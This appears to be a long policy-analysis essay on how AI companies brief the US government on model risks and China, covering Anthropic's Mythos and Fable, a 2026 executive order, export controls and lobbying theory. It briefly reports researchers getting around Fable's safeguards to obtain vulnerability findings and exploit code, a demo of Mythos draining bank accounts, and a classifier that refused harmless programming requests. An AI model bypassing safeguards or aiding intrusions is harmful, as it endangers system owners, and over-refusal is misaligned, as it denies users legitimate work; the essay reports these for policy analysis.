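Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk in March. By April, however, officials wanted its Mythos model. Fortune (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, planned to sound out Dario Amodei about Mythos at a meeting scheduled for 17 April. The White House afterwards called that day's meeting with Amodei "productive and constructive". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) described the administration as seeking wider access to the model.

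On 13 May Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing with a live demonstration. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports, citing The Hill, that Logan Graham and Josh Tilstra led it. Graham was from the team that looks for dangerous abilities in Anthropic's models, and Tilstra was from its national security policy team. One attendee said that members of both parties focused on keeping America's advantage in AI, which "came down to preserving our edge on compute power". Anthropic had been requesting chip controls with the same aim since 2025. Members also asked how the supply chain label was affecting the government's use of Mythos. An aide came away convinced that federal agencies urgently needed access to the best American models.

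The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) describes a closed demonstration that Garbarino attended. Anthropic had Mythos find a weakness in a bank's software and use it to take money out of customers' accounts. Mythos then found the weakness again and repaired it. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino told Punchbowl News.

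A live demonstration is better evidence than Altman's reported "I've heard things" in 2017, because the audience can see the model work. But it is still limited, because the company chooses the target. Members would have needed to know how closely the system resembled a real bank's, how often Mythos failed, and whether an older model could have done the same. The published account includes none of this information.

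Secondhand accounts made Mythos sound more powerful. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), as his source. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes an anonymous official who gave a milder version. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public couldn't find out which version was right.

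### The June executive order

Trump spent his first year back in office removing rules on AI, but by early May 2026 his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) traced the change to Mythos and similar systems. Some officials compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Trump pulled an early version of the executive order over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

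He signed the final version on 2 June. In White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, he gave agencies 60 days to design a review with these steps:

1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to set a threshold for hacking ability. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches the threshold.
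3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the partners get access, so a full review could start well over a month before the public can use the model. Being chosen as a partner also has commercial value, because partners can use the model before their competitors. A&O Shearman, a law firm, points out that Trump gave no criteria for choosing partners.

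Developers can skip the review. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. That suited Altman, although he had suggested licenses for powerful models in 2023. On 3 June he visited the White House and Congress, and planned to argue against requiring government approval for new models, according to Ground News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*. The May draft had already ruled out mandatory approval, Tech Policy Press notes, so his visit can't explain that part of the order.

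Anthropic had some influence on the design. It wrote at the end of June that it had worked for ten weeks with the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies as the government developed its approach. This work would have started around the third week of April, when the two companies were also briefing Congress.

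### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations and put Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. 9to5Mac quotes an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

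A warning from Amazon had set this off. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate a problem with Fable, though the problem could still have been minor.

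Anthropic argued that this one was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after two weeks of further checks, reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious stake in this result, but officials with Amazon's report could easily test it by giving the other models the same task.

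The legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Lutnick treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

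Lutnick treated similar models differently. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so performance on that test can't explain why OpenAI faced no export order like Anthropic's. Both companies had offered their models only to vetted users. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) cited reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order.

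On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that he acted after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it refused harmless programming requests more often than before.

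When the models returned, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious ways around those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for government testing. The June order had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic lost its two best models ten days after the order and regained them while promising more of that access. This gave other developers good reason to brief the government before a release, even though the order didn't require it.

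Anthropic didn't get the lasting rules it asked for. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law, with clear technical grounds and the same treatment for every developer.

### OpenAI's talks before GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. In a statement that Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI said it had shown the government what the models could do and limited the release at the government's request. It called the limited release a "short-term step" toward wider availability in the following weeks.

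Altman talked with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July after getting what it called a green light from government leaders. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman gave no details of those changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the talks made GPT-5.6 safer. OpenAI might have strengthened the model's safeguards, changed who could use it, or done something unrelated to safety.

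Altman said that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next one to go more smoothly. In the same interview, he said reports that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5% stake contained "a lot of inaccuracies", which was not a clear denial. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit from the releases it was reviewing.

### The late July briefing on Astra

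Altman returned to Washington on 29 and 30 July to brief officials on OpenAI's next model, Astra. Semafor reported that he was due to meet Bessent and Lutnick and expected to see lawmakers. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests.

Accounts from before and after the trip differ in emphasis. Beforehand, The Next Web (2026) cited an Axios report that Altman would push for quick approval. The Axios report itself, *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026), adds that he planned to promote teams of AI agents and "knowledge per dollar", a measure of AI's value to businesses. After the meetings, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he had mainly discussed what Astra could do, but had also talked about building tools that would let the government slow AI development in the future.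 Neither Axios article includes slides or test results, and much of the first describes plans, so it is unclear how hard he pressed for quick approval.

OpenAI also helped shape the review that Astra would go through. Semafor reported that OpenAI had worked with Anthropic and Google to comment on a draft. Officials have good reason to consult developers, who know how long tests take and what access testers need. But OpenAI's competitors and outside researchers couldn't check whether its suggestions had weakened the review, because the White House decided not to publish the framework.

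On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia met in Washington to go over the draft. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some secrecy makes sense because hackers could learn from the NSA's tests, but that doesn't explain why the public can't see how long a review takes or what happens when a model does badly. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reports that the companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, while lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

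In early September Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He told Axios that the review was voluntary but "we of course did it", and *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) also quotes him calling it a "productive process". OpenAI began releasing Astra the same week, having rated its hacking ability "critical", a level it had never before given a model. Neither side published the government's findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for changes.

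Congress may still impose tougher rules. In December, House Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new regulation, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026).

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many critics think that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their models to make them look powerful. A bank that hears Mythos can break into banks, for example, will want to use it to check its own systems first. Critics also argue that companies exaggerate the danger to encourage strict rules, which are easier for a large company to follow than for a small one. David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Altman told Axios that "doomerism" in pursuit of power or control was "really bad".

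The warnings did coincide with high demand for Mythos. The administration sought wider access to it while its ban on Anthropic's products was in force, and access to Mythos was a major topic at the G7 summit in June. But this demand doesn't show that the warnings were false, because an accurate warning about a powerful product can increase demand as much as a false one.

The June export controls are evidence against a purely cynical explanation, though weaker than they look. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, when the controls suddenly forced it to withdraw its best product from hundreds of millions of people. No sensible company would plan that as marketing. But Anthropic didn't choose the controls and probably didn't expect them, so they can't show whether it had been sincere. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher,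 thought the company had brought them on itself by describing its product as a munition, writing that "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The restrictions that Anthropic voluntarily placed on its own models are more informative. It kept Mythos off general sale for months, and it set Fable's classifiers so strictly that many users complained. It also required 30 days of data retention for Fable, which it said had real drawbacks with customers. A company that only wanted attention could have issued the same warnings and sold the model anyway. Still, limiting access can make a product seem more desirable, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it was short of computing power, so it may not have been able to serve everyone.

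Outside tests are the best way to check the warnings. In April, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The institute chose the task itself and doesn't sell AI models, so its results support the warning much more strongly than a demonstration by Anthropic would.

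The test's simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the same attack.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a similar point when they asked the government to lift the export controls. The Associated Press reports that they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them used such tools at work, so they also had a stake in the decision, but the CyberGym scores support their claim.

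Anthropic's warning that Mythos could do serious damage is therefore well supported. Its claims to be ahead of everyone else, which are the most useful for selling a product, have weaker support. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", although OpenAI had published a slightly higher CyberGym score eight days earlier. One test can't settle which model is better overall. In the same post, Anthropic argued that Fable was safe to sell because, with its safeguards on, it offered attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Both statements can be true, since Fable has safeguards that Mythos lacks, and each helped Anthropic sell the model it described.

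## What a government can learn from a company with a stake in the answer

Since 2017, AI companies have used much the same claim about China to support very different requests.

| Case | Claim | Evidence offered | Who could check it | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 (reported) | China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | "I've heard things" | Intelligence agencies | Billions of dollars | An official dismissed the claim; no sign of the money |
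| OpenAI, March 2025 | America's lead is small and shrinking | DeepSeek's R1 | Anyone, for released models | Relief from state laws, fair use, help with data centers | Easier permits; no preemption or copyright rule |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI may arrive by 2027, and chips help decide who leads | Its own tests of R1, press reports, a forecast | Government testers, except for the forecast | Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Limits on the H20 in April, a reversal in July |
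| Nvidia, 2025 | Without American chips, China will turn to Huawei | R1, the number of developers on its platforms | Commerce Department, in part | Freedom to sell to China | Permission to sell the H20, later the H200 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | China is adding power plants much faster | Public statistics | Anyone | 100 gigawatts a year, a 35% tax credit | Some help with grids and minerals; neither the target nor the credit |
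| OpenAI and Anthropic, February 2026 | Chinese companies copy American models | Private account records | Mostly the companies themselves | Help against copying; for Anthropic, chip controls too | A White House memo and a sanctions bill within ten weeks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, April–July 2026 | Their own new models can break into computer systems | Demonstrations and test results | Government testers with access | Mainly freedom to release the models | Temporary export controls on Anthropic, then voluntary reviews |

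Six of the seven cases rest on a claim about China. In the seventh, the companies described their own models, and a committee chairman brought up China in response.

The requests changed much more than the claim did. OpenAI used competition with China to ask for money in 2017, for lighter rules and free training data in March 2025, and for electricity that October. Anthropic cited R1 to argue for fewer chip sales to China, and Nvidia cited it to argue for more. An official can't use a fact to choose between opposite policies if it supports both.

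Because of this pattern, officials should judge each request separately, even after they accept that China is close. The claim may still be true. The Soviet threat was real in the 1950s, even though Congress cited national defense when it paid for highways and student loans.

The claims that anyone could check, such as OpenAI's figures on power plants, were mostly accurate. But companies know which statements other people can test, so accurate public numbers are weak evidence of how careful the same company is in private briefings.

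### Theories of lobbying as information

Economists have studied this problem as a game between a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) assumed that the receiver knows the sender's interests, and found that the sender reports only a broad range in which the truth lies. When the two sides' interests are closer, the ranges can be narrower and the receiver learns more.

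An example of their model shows why. Suppose China's closeness runs from 0 (far behind) to 1 (level), and an official considers every value equally likely. The official wants a response that matches the true value, while the company always wants a response 0.1 higher. The company can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true. If the official believed exact numbers, the company would add 0.1 to each one.

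The company can still credibly send one of two vague messages, "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The official responds with the middle of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true value is exactly 0.3, the company wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the lower response when the true value is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted a response at least 0.25 above the true value, even two vague messages would not be credible, and the official would learn nothing.

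The government can't check OpenAI's statement that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing," which is about as precise as such a statement can be and still be credible. Clark's estimate that R1 was six months behind deserved more weight than a number the government couldn't check, because the government could download R1 and test it.

*Lobbying and Asymmetric Information* (Potters and van Winden, 1992) found that when interests partly conflict, lobbying can inform officials only if the message costs the group something and the group's preferences point in the "right direction", which roughly means that it gains more from persuading officials when its claim is true. Suppose a campaign costs 5, and the policy is worth 8 to a company if China is close but only 3 if it isn't. The company will pay for the campaign only if China is close, so officials can infer from the lobbying that China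 is close.

Most of the requests in the table fail this test. A 35% tax credit is worth about the same to OpenAI however close China is. Anthropic's request for chip controls does better, since weakening Chinese developers is worth more to Anthropic if they are close enough to take its customers. But the request costs Anthropic far too little, since its lobbying spending is trivial for a company of its size.

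Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, proved that lobbying can also be partly informative when it has a moderate cost and the official already leans the group's way. Potters and van Winden had concluded that, under some conditions, lobbying would reveal either everything or nothing. In the partly informative case, a company with a false claim might lobby some of the time, so a company's lobbying would be only weak evidence that its claim is true.

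Lobbyists spend most of their effort on officials who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if their aim is to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers a different theory, that lobbying usually works by helping allies. Legislators care about many issues and have too few staff to cover them all. A lobbyist provides research, political intelligence and labor on one issue, so a sympathetic legislator can do more about it without changing their mind.

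OpenAI's February 2026 memo on copying fits this theory well, since it gave new material to a committee that already believed the accusation.

Hall and Deardorff also doubt that lobbyists' information persuades many legislators, who can get it from committee reports, colleagues, the White House and their own districts. This is a good objection for claims about public Chinese models, but a much weaker one for an unreleased OpenAI model, because almost everything an official knows about it comes from OpenAI. Companies can therefore mislead officials more easily about their own models, while briefings on China probably matter more for helping people who are already worried than for persuading others.

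### How far to believe a report

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is close behind. A company always reports "close" when this is true. When it is false, the company still reports "close" with probability L. After hearing the report, the official should believe it with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7L)

If L is 0, the company never gives a false alarm, and the official can be certain. If L is 0.5, the official should be only 46% confident. If L is 1, the company says the same thing whatever the facts, and the official should stay at 30% confidence. An official who assumes L is 0 when it is 0.5 will feel certain, although more than half of such reports are false.

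L doesn't measure dishonesty. An executive who sincerely believes every rumor about China will also raise false alarms.

In this example, the company never reports "not close" when China is close, so the official can fully trust that answer. Real companies make mistakes in both directions, but a statement still deserves extra weight when it hurts the company's own case. Clark's caveat that R1 posed no materially new risk is one such statement.

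Officials can lower L by making false reports less profitable. Suppose a false report gains the company 10, but the company loses 40 if a check exposes it. If the chance of a check is p, the expected profit from the false report is 10 − 40p, so honesty is more profitable only if p is above one in four. If the company also loses the 10 when caught, the threshold falls to one in five.

This assumes that every check finds the error. If a check finds it only half the time, officials need to check more than half of all reports. If the gain is larger than 40, the penalty alone won't deter a false report even if officials are certain to detect it. A tax credit could be worth billions, while the usual penalty for a bad forecast about China is some embarrassment. No company in the table is publicly known to have received a formal penalty for an inaccurate threat claim.

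Checking a lobbyist's claims takes time and money, so officials have a reason to skip it. Rasmusen's *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (1993) studied politicians who would like to rely on a lobbyist's private knowledge without verifying it. *Lobbying when the Decisionmaker can acquire independent information* (1997), a comment on his article, showed that he had missed a plausible outcome of his model and concluded that lobbying does not always fully replace an official's own investigation.

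Officials can also ask for evidence that a company can withhold but can't fake. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Officials assume the worst about anything missing, so a company with a decent result has a reason to show it. At a demonstration like the one with the bank, a member of Congress could ask how often the model had failed and treat a refusal to answer as a bad sign.

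This works less well when a company has a good reason for secrecy. OpenAI can't publish its customers' conversations, and Anthropic would ruin its biological weapons tests by publishing the questions. An official with clearance could examine both in private, which would be much better than assuming the company's evidence is weak because it isn't public.

### Why rival companies don't correct each other

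Officials often deal with biased advice by hearing from the other side, which works well when rivals dispute the facts. After Nvidia called Anthropic's smuggling stories "tall tales", journalists examined the customs cases. OpenAI's scores on hacking tests also gave officials a reason to doubt that Anthropic's Mythos was uniquely powerful.

But rivals have little reason to challenge a premise they both use. Although Anthropic and Nvidia fought over chip sales, neither would gain by arguing that China was far behind or that the race had no finish line.

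Agreement among companies can also seem like confirmation. In the example above, with L at 0.5, three independent reports of "close" would justify a belief of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5³), or about 77%. If all three companies rely on the same evidence, their reports justify a belief of only 46%, the same as one report would. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta all pointed to DeepSeek, so an official who heard from all four heard mostly about the same developer's models.

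A government statement that repeats a company's claim may not be independent evidence for it. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation on 8 September. The accusation strongly supports OpenAI and Anthropic if the agencies found their own evidence, but adds much less if they relied on the companies' account records.

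Outsiders are more likely to question the focus on frontier models, because frontier developers have little reason to tell officials that a cheap, specialized model may be the bigger military danger. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that Washington worries too much about the largest language models and the chips that train them. It points out that Ukraine's military uses small models on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, and it cites a Chinese dataset for training a system to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

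The examples show that small models can be dangerous weapons, but they don't show that large ones such as Mythos are harmless. Officials should probably worry about both, which is hard when most of their briefings come from companies that build or supply the large ones.

Bringing in opponents doesn't guarantee that everyone examines the same evidence either. Tran and colleagues describe a study of congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties, which found that only 5% of the research papers they cited were cited by both sides.

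### The missile gap

The United States had badly overestimated a rival before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and two months later it launched the satellite Sputnik. American intelligence agencies estimated in August 1958 that the Soviets could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians began to talk of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

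The agencies had good evidence that the missile worked but very little about how many the Soviets were building. They estimated what Soviet factories could produce, and many readers mistook this for a forecast of actual production. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and flights over it stopped after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

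The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave much higher estimates than the Army and Navy. Its officers may have believed their numbers, but they also had a budget to defend.

Satellite photographs settled the argument. American satellites began returning them in August 1960 and soon covered far more Soviet territory than the planes had. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably about four. Even after this correction showed that the United States was far ahead, it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

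OpenAI made a similar leap in its October 2025 letter when it inferred a threat in AI from the power plants China had built. The Soviet case also shows that rivals can exaggerate their own strength, and that government agencies, like companies, can have a stake in the answer.

The comparison fails in other ways. In 1960 many Americans wrongly thought they were behind or soon would be. AI companies have mostly told officials that America is ahead by a small margin, and independent tests broadly support that claim. The Air Force was part of the government, and Congress controlled its budget, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies with their own customers and investors.

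Missile launchers are also large objects that a satellite can count, and a good count in 1961 stayed useful for months. AI rankings change faster. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times. But anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, while Americans had no such access to Soviet missiles.

### Independent measures of the gap with China

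The Commerce Department's CAISI runs the US government's own tests. In its first DeepSeek report, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model won on almost every test. In software engineering and hacking, it solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

CAISI later began expressing the gap in months. CAISI (2026) explains the method, which comes from the scoring of school exams, in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model i gets an ability score θᵢ and each task j a difficulty score δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

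pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, then looks for an older American model with about the same ability. On its published scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

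The choice of tests makes a large difference. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it looked about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored at least 96% on three sets of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's result is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores, and developers can't train on private questions.

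The Chinese developer Z.ai made a similar claim for its GLM-5.2, placing the model's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The testers' choices also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI didn't use a prompt Z.ai had supplied.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models only on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also let them attack simulated networks. It didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

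Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and uses it to compare the best Chinese and American models over time. It separately compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is not the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, although most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

| Source | What it compared | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models overall | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
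| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models overall | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

China's released models are therefore close behind America's, as the companies said, but it is less clear that the gap is shrinking. UK AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models through most of 2025. But Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 1.70% in 2025 and at 2.7% in 2026, the latter according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

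Percentages can make a gap look much smaller than it is. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between DeepSeek and its US rivals at 3%, the lowest yet, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench tests, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The next month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported a gap of 65 to 47 on another index, whose makers had recently changed their method. It also cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months and suggested that the gap could grow to nine. A company could cite Bloomberg to alarm officials or Tom's Hardware to reassure them.

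A gap in months is easier to understand, but it also depends on the method. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind if measured from the January model it beats, five months if measured from the July model it fails to match, and eight months if measured from a straight line between the two American scores.

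The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a range of 141.0 to 147.2. The low end matches a small OpenAI model from January 2025, and the high end nearly matches xAI's Grok 4 from July. This uncertainty alone could change the estimated gap by about six months.

A single overall score also doesn't show large differences between skills. Kimi K3 ranked third overall, but American and British testers found it far behind the best American models in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks on a browser's software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20. The testers called their results preliminary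 because they had used only a few tests.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying could explain the difference. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. The difference is consistent with the White House's accusation against Moonshot, but it could also arise if the company had put less work into its model's hacking ability.

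CAISI has a stake in the answer as well. It is part of the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports and promotes American technology. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The British institute and Epoch also found Chinese models behind, which is a good reason to trust CAISI's general result, but not necessarily Lutnick's description of it.

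All of these tests cover models that outsiders can use. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but to test American models with some safeguards turned off, it needed special versions that only their developers could provide. In this respect, the US government can examine an open-weight Chinese model more freely than those American models. It can't do the same with models that Chinese companies have not released.

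The size of the gap now matters for safety policy too. In September 2026 Amodei argued that democracies could slow AI development by no more than their lead over China. On that reasoning, an eight-month lead would allow twice the delay of a four-month lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

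## Whether the briefings strengthen race thinking inside the government

Many officials in Washington describe AI as a race that the United States must win. Company briefings on China may have strengthened that belief, or they may mostly have repeated what officials already thought. More careful briefings would change little if officials would have wanted to race anyway, but if they learned the idea from companies, checking the companies' claims more thoroughly could change policy.

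### What amplification would look like

Briefings amplify race thinking if they leave officials more committed to it than they would otherwise have been. There are three signs to look for:

- Officials adopt a claim from a company that they did not believe before.
- They state the claim with more confidence than the evidence allows, for example by dropping a caveat.
- They stop listening to people who doubt it.

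The accusation that Chinese companies copy American models shows the second sign, because a witness gave Congress news reports of OpenAI's own accusation as independent support for it. Repeating a company's claim doesn't by itself show that briefings strengthened race thinking, because a senator who has distrusted China for 20 years may quote OpenAI only as a new example of what they already believed.

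Ideally, researchers would record officials' views on China before and after a briefing and compare them with the views of similar officials who missed it. This is very hard because the meetings are closed. Researchers have instead interviewed experts, read hearing transcripts and tried to work out who said what first.

### The claim that the race began as a fiction

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the race narrative. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his conclusion that the narrative "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the narrative come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people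 who promote it also benefit from it, through investment, lighter rules or influence. He thinks there is a real race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged China's ambitions. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), he and Cave wrote that talk of a race also reflected real changes, including China's announced goal of leading the world in AI. The goal he calls a fiction is to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and use it to dominate everyone else. The two positions are compatible because a country can want the best AI industry without pursuing that goal.

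In 2026 he and three co-authors traced how technology companies had used the story. One of them summarized the work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which gives these examples:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead of American ones.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI".
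- In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race.
- That August, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that opposes policies it thinks would help China gain AI superiority. It raised over $100 million.

These examples show that companies have told the story for years and had reasons to, but not that officials believed it because of them. Transformer also points out that the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI were warning about China. But before that, Pentagon officials were using China to persuade reluctant companies. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage because its employees objected, and in 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's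 ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

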